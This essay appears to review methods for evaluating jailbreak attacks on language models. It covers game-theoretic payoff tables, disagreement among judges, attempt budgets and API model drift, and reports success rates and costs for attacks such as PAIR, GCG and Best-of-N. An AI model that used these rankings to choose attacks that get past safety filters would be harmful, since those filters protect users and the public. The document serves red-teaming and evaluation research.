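The test closest to red teaming used a simulated network of language-model agents. The attacker uses prompt injection, and a compromised agent may still finish its ordinary task while passing the attack on to others. The defender gets only noisy signals of trouble and can inspect, re-prompt, reset or isolate an agent. The payoff table had seven strategies per side, and 36 of its 49 cells had already been measured. RWPS needed to measure one more cell to reach its lowest exploitability, while the same method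 choosing cells at random needed four.

In that test, the neural networks predicted the 13 remaining cells worse than a flat average would have. Lanier and colleagues instead used a simpler model that predicts each cell from the general strength of its row and column. Such a model could not predict both that JAIL-CON-CIT would be the most successful attack on GPT-5.1 and that Mousetrap would beat it on GPT-OSS-120B.

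Choosing cells well also doesn't reduce the noise within each cell. The weighted bound depends on the true payoffs, which are unknown outside an experiment, so the analyst has to use a looser guarantee calculated from measurements alone. With four simulations per measured cell, this guarantee was between about 0.5 and 0.9, although the actual exploitability was at most about 0.06. Lanier and colleagues calculate that a guarantee of 0.05 in their smooth game would take 408 simulations in each of 80 cells, or 18 times as many simulations as their full table. The noise in those simulations had a standard deviation of 0.1. For a single success-or-failure result, the standard deviation can be 0.5, which raises the requirement about 25-fold, to more than 10,000 goals per cell.

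### From finding an equilibrium to ranking every attack

All these guarantees concern how much a player could gain by leaving the equilibrium. A ranking also has to put the losing attacks in order, and the equilibrium doesn't depend on that order. Suppose an attack's true score against the defender's mixture is 0.05, its predicted score is 0.20, and the value of the game is 0.30. The attack stays outside the support, so the error doesn't affect the equilibrium, but it could move the attack up several places in the ranking.

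Measuring the whole required set avoids this problem for equilibrium regret. In the example with 228 cells, the set of 84 includes all 19 attacks against the three defences in the support, and those 57 cells determine every attack's score. RWPS instead favours cells in which both strategies are likely to be in the equilibrium, and Lanier and colleagues acknowledge that it covers too few of the others. A weak attack's score may therefore consist largely of predictions. Progressive sampling has a milder version of this problem because it stops measuring weak attacks early, which leaves their scores imprecise. Neither method can safely skip cells when the score is worst-case per-target regret, which depends on every cell.

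Measuring every relevant cell still leaves the defender's mixture uncertain, and a mixture can be almost optimal and still give a very different ranking. In the worked table, suppose the defender uses Llama 2 90% of the time and Vicuna 10%. DeepInception's success rate is then 0.302 and PAP's is 0.298. The defender does only 0.002 worse than at the exact equilibrium, but PAP's regret drops from 0.08 to 0.004. Even a guarantee that the estimated equilibrium is within 0.002 of a true one, which would be much tighter than any in this literature, would not determine PAP's regret.

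If DeepInception truly does better on Vicuna than on Llama 2 by 0.02, detecting that gap with 80% power would take about 8,400 independent goals on each model, more than the 7,826 in Franco's study.

It is more practical to report each attack's regret as a range over all the mixtures that are nearly as good for the defender as the equilibrium. If we allow mixtures that leave the defender up to 0.01 worse off, DeepInception's regret in the worked table runs from 0 to about 0.01, PAP's from 0 to 0.08, and AutoDAN's from 0.22 to 0.30. These ranges are calculated as if the published rates were exact, so sampling error would widen them. Even before accounting for that error, AutoDAN ranks well below the other two, and DeepInception and PAP cannot be ranked against each other from this table.

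## Payoff errors that more queries do not remove

Random sampling error shrinks as the number of goals grows, but systematic error doesn't, because it pushes a cell's value in the same direction every time. Suppose an attack works on 3% of goals but the judge marks 96% as successes. With 5,000 goals, the confidence interval extends only about half a percentage point either side of 96%, which makes the wrong estimate look precise.

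### One set of attacks, three judges

Nguyen and colleagues tried three judges:

- *Keyword matching* counts a response as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list.
- A *fine-tuned classifier* gives each response a risk score and counts anything above 0.5. Its developers trained it on pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness.
- The *Qwen3 judge*, used in the worked example, passes a response that is not a refusal if its ratings for specificity and persuasiveness, each from 1 to 5, add up to at least 7.

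The low-resource language attack succeeded in 96.0% of the 150 goal-model pairs under keyword matching, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under the Qwen3 judge. Of the eight attacks, it had the highest average success rate under keyword matching and the classifier, and the lowest under the Qwen3 judge.

Nguyen and colleagues then read the 50 Vicuna responses that went to the classifier. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English. For example, when asked for a letter falsely accusing someone to their employer, it returned a clumsy restatement of the request. Only the other 19 responses could be real answers, but the classifier reported 40 successes, so it must have counted at least 21 of the translations as successes.

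The Qwen3 judge may still be wrong in other cases. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels to check it against. The same Qwen3 model also writes PAP's prompts and scores PAIR's attempts during the search, so its scores may favour those two attacks. DeepInception's success rate was 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under the Qwen3 judge, perhaps because the two judges use different definitions of success.

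The game has a different equilibrium under each judge. The solutions below are new calculations from the published rates. Under keyword matching, the attacker uses low-resource languages and the defender chooses Llama 2 at equilibrium, with a value of 0.92. No other attack does better against Llama 2, and the low-resource attack does worse against it than against either of the other models.

Under the classifier, the equilibrium is mixed. The strategies in its support have these success rates:

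| | Llama 2 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| PAIR | 0.60 | 0.34 |

If the attacker uses low-resource languages with probability $p$, the two models are equally good for the defender when

$$0.50p+0.60(1-p)=0.58p+0.34(1-p),$$

which gives $p=13/17$. If the defender uses Llama 2 with probability $q$, the two attacks do equally well when

$$0.50q+0.58(1-q)=0.60q+0.34(1-q),$$

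so $q=12/17$. The value is $8.9/17$, or about 0.52. Vicuna would raise the attacker's success rate to 0.72, so the defender never uses it, and none of the other six attacks reaches 0.10 against the defender's mixture.

The equilibrium regrets under the three judges are:

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| PAIR | 0.04 | 0 | 0.22 |
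| Rewriting | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| DeepInception | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0 |
| GCG | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| PAP | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| AutoDAN | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| ICA | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.30 |

A red team that picked its attack by keyword matching would use low-resource languages against Llama 2 and succeed on one goal in 50, according to the Qwen3 judge. It would make the same kind of mistake if it used plain averages.

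A few comparisons hold under all three judges. PAIR and GCG have lower regret than AutoDAN and ICA, and the defender puts most or all of its weight on Llama 2 and none on Vicuna. An analyst who saves every response can check which comparisons hold across judges without querying the targets again.

Judges disagree outside this small study too. In PandaBench, Shen and colleagues compared a rule that looks for refusals with three language-model judges. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.07 to 0.13 between the rule and the models. The rule also gave much higher success rates throughout.

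### How an attack can win by fooling the judge

A judge's *true positive rate* $t$ is the fraction of real successes that it recognises, and its *false positive rate* $f$ is the fraction of failures that it counts as successes. If an attack's true success rate is $u$, the rate the judge reports is on average

$$\hat u=t\,u+f\,(1-u).$$

An attack that never works still scores $f$. In a ranking by average success, this error places the attack too high but leaves the other attacks' scores unchanged, whereas in a ranking by regret, the attack can become the benchmark against which the others' regrets are measured. Under keyword matching, the benchmark for the other seven attacks is one that, at least on Vicuna, mostly produced translations.

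An attack that only fools the judge can also change the ranking of the other attacks, because the defender changes its weights in response. For example, we can add an invented attack to the Qwen3 judge's success rates. The attack never works, but the judge wrongly counts it as successful on 60% of goals against Llama 2 and on none against the other two models. The defender then cuts Llama 2's weight from 100% to about 60% and spreads the rest over the other two models. AutoDAN's regret falls from 0.30 to 0.15 and it overtakes PAIR, whose regret is 0.21, even though the success rates of the real attacks have not changed.

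The problem gets worse when the analyst searches for new attacks to add to the game, because the search favors whatever the judge scores highest. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from four open-weight models. Two of the attacks it studies rely on a judge. GCG-REINFORCE uses a judge's verdicts to guide its search, while Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 versions of a request with randomly changed characters and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. Human ratings of harm did not clearly rise as the attacks' searches went on.

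Repeated attempts give a judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge counts 1% of failed responses as successes, and its mistakes are independent, an attack with 50 attempts per goal will appear to succeed on 39.5% of goals even if every attempt fails. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's *precision*, the fraction of reported successes that people confirmed.

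The study found that judges do little better than chance, but people labelled only responses that one automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This leaves out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The flagged responses still matter most for regret, because attacks reach the top of the ranking by producing them.

### Errors that differ between targets

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems, A and B, on which an attack has the same true success rate of 0.5. The judge correctly labels 80% of the responses from each system, but the measured success rate is 0.46 for A and 0.60 for B because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two. These figures imply a true positive rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16 on A, against 0.90 and 0.30 on B. The success rates in two cells may therefore not be comparable even when the judge is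 equally accurate on both.

Averaging over the two systems would give 0.53, only slightly too high. In the game, however, the defender puts all its weight on A even though it has no real reason to prefer either system, so every attack's score depends on A alone.

Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case, in which an earlier study found that its judges, one based on rules and one on GPT-4, often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this error with other models. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate on one Llama model's responses to unmodified requests and 58% accurate on those of a larger Gemma model.

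As with the near-copy of Vicuna, PAP's regret would fall to zero if DeepInception had two fewer successes on that model. Two false positives among the 1,200 verdicts behind the worked table could therefore determine whether PAP ties for first, although they would change DeepInception's average success rate by only about 0.01.

Equilibrium regret has one advantage over an average. A judge's errors on targets that the defender's mixture doesn't use affect the regret only if they are large enough to change that mixture, whereas an average includes all of them.

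### Correcting the reported rates

If the analyst knows the judge's error rates, solving the earlier formula for the true success rate gives

$$u=\frac{\hat u-f}{t-f}.$$

This is $(0.46-0.16)/0.60=0.5$ for system A and $(0.60-0.30)/0.60=0.5$ for system B. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the boundaries set for them, applies the same correction to a judge that reports too many violations. It uses the corrected figures to check its main results, not to replace them.

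The correction divides by $t-f$, which magnifies the sampling error. With $t-f=0.6$, the analyst needs nearly three times as many goals for the same precision. If the judge is no better than chance, $t=f$ and no number of goals can recover the true rate.

The judge's error rates must also be specific to each cell, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting them separately for each target and attack. With 100 human labels per cell, the worked table would need 2,400 labels, and the estimated rates would still have sampling error. Human labels can also be wrong, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that treating them as the truth carries their errors into the judge's estimated error rates.

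Multiplying a judge's success rate by its precision takes less human review, since people need to read only the responses that the judge flagged, but it leaves out the successes that the judge missed. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) ran two judges on the same responses. One flagged 4.4% of them as harmful and the other 0.3%. A blind human audit of 500 responses confirmed 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. The audit also found harm in 3% of the responses that both judges had passed, with an interval from 1% to 9%. If the 3% estimate is accurate, harmful responses that both judges missed make up nearly 3% of the total, several times the 0.6% that the first judge flagged correctly.

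Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* finds that on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. It recommends collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first. It also offers a list of 41 requests that judges handle more consistently, with an average accuracy of 70%. Using that list would make the cells more reliable but would change which goals are tested, and the goals that are easy to judge may not be the ones that matter most.

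Nguyen and colleagues advise keeping the judge that guides an attack separate from the one that scores it. In a growing game, the search for new attacks should therefore never use the final judge's verdicts.

### A cell is a curve over budgets

Even with a perfect judge, a cell needs a number of attempts attached to it. Goals differ in difficulty, so if one attempt works on goal $g$ with probability $p_g$, the cell is the average over $n$ goals of the chance of at least one success in $K$ independent attempts:

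$$u(K)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{g=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_g)^K\big].$$

DeepInception's success rate on Vicuna rose from 32% with one response per goal to 66% with five. If every goal had the same 32% chance of success per response, five responses would have succeeded on about 85% of goals. The smaller rise is consistent with some goals being harder than others.

In the same experiment, Nguyen and colleagues cut the rewriting attack from five searches of up to five rounds each to one such search, and its success rate fell from 64% to 16%. Rewriting had led DeepInception by 32 percentage points under the original settings, but it trailed by 50 when each attack was limited to five responses. The number of attempts does not explain the whole reversal, because the change also gave rewriting fewer starting points.

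*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the ranking of two attacks reversed when only the number of attempts changed. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack called ADV-LLM had a higher success rate than random changes to the text when each had one attempt per goal. By 15 attempts, the random changes had the higher rate.

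More attempts can also change which target the defender chooses. Suppose each attempt against target 1 has a 60% chance of success on half the goals and no chance on the rest, while each attempt against target 2 has a 5% chance on every goal. With one attempt per goal, the attack succeeds on 30% of goals against target 1 and 5% against target 2, so the defender uses target 2. With 14 attempts, the rates are 50% and 51%, so the defender switches to target 1. Average success over the two targets would rise smoothly with the number of attempts, but equilibrium regret would suddenly start scoring every attack on target 1 instead of target 2.

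Unequal attempt budgets within one table also affect regret more than they affect averages, because the other attacks may be measured against the one with the most attempts. Sending each unmodified request to Llama 2 a hundred times scored 50% under the Qwen3 judge, 80% under the classifier and 100% under keyword matching. Each score was higher than that of any of the eight attacks on that model under the same judge. Some of the responses counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request.

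Measuring the whole curve takes many queries, so researchers have tried to predict it. Feng and colleagues assume that the chances $p_g$ follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. The fraction of goals still unbroken then falls approximately as a power law, $K^{-a}$. The exponent $a$ depends on how many goals are nearly impossible to break. If 40% of goals are unbroken after 100 attempts and $a=0.3$, about 20% will be unbroken after 1,000. When they used results from 100 attempts to predict success at 1,000, their average error was under two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler baseline.

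Biroli disputes that any fixed exponent exists. He made up to 10,000 random variations of each of 400 harmful requests and tested them on two small Qwen models. The exponent rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred. At an exponent of 0.1, doubling the attempts breaks about 7% of the remaining requests, and at 2 it breaks 75% of them. With enough attempts, only the hardest request on the list is left, and the failure rate then drops exponentially. Biroli attributes this exponential drop to the finite length of the list, not to the model.

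These results conflict less than they seem to. On the smaller Qwen model, Feng and colleagues' method was as accurate as Biroli's up to about 300 variations, and less accurate beyond that. Most of Biroli's variations added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which requires access to the weights. His theory also doesn't cover attacks like PAIR that learn from earlier attempts. Still, an analyst shouldn't fill a payoff cell for 10,000 attempts by extending a line fitted to the first 100.

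It is safer to solve the game separately at several measured budgets and report each attack's regret at each one. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of attempts, counting calls to helper models separately, and giving the unmodified request the same number of attempts as the attack. Settings other than the number of attempts also matter. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* finds that PAIR, when run with other prompt templates and search depths, succeeded on requests that its best configuration had missed.

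Some researchers combine success and budget into a single score. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives a success less credit the more extra queries it took, but the discount never exceeds 20%. Under the original settings on Vicuna, rewriting's score of 0.64 would fall no lower than 0.51, still far above DeepInception's 0.32. *AI Security Leaderboard* instead estimates the cost of finding a jailbreak that works on more than 75% of requests in one area of harm. With random search, the estimate was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Using a dollar cost avoids having to choose $K$, but here it compares targets, not attack methods.

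### Targets that change while the table is being filled

Many targets are available only through a provider's API, and the provider can change the model behind it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 such endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They sent only the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers looked for shifts much larger than an endpoint's usual variation.

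They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a team that filled a table with 12 hosted targets over four months should expect three or four changes. The rate varied by provider, from no detected changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints to 2.2 a year at Fireworks. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, so a model with public weights is a stable target only if the team runs its own copy.

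Chauvin and colleagues couldn't tell whether a provider had altered the model or only its software or hardware, and no provider confirmed a specific change, so the effect on attack success is unknown. But performance on ordinary tasks can change. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models on materials-science predictions for 18 months and found that performance varied by 9% for GPT-4 and 19% for GPT-3.5.

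Changes that providers make in response to jailbreaks distort a comparison most. If a team tests attack X in January, the provider strengthens its filter in February, and the team tests attack Y in March, both results are recorded in the same column although the attacks faced different targets. Y then looks worse than it is. Averaging over all the targets dilutes this error, but if the defender's mixture puts all its weight on that column, the whole error goes into Y's regret.

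A team can limit the damage from a change in the target by running every attack on it in the same few days and switching between attacks from goal to goal, so that the change affects all the attacks about equally. *AI Security Leaderboard* gives the week to which its results apply. Chauvin and colleagues' check costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, so a team could run it throughout the experiment, but only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on one large gateway return the probabilities it needs. For the rest, the team can run the same attack at the beginning and end of testing. If its success rate has moved by more than sampling error would explain, the team has to add the changed model as a new column and run every attack on it again.
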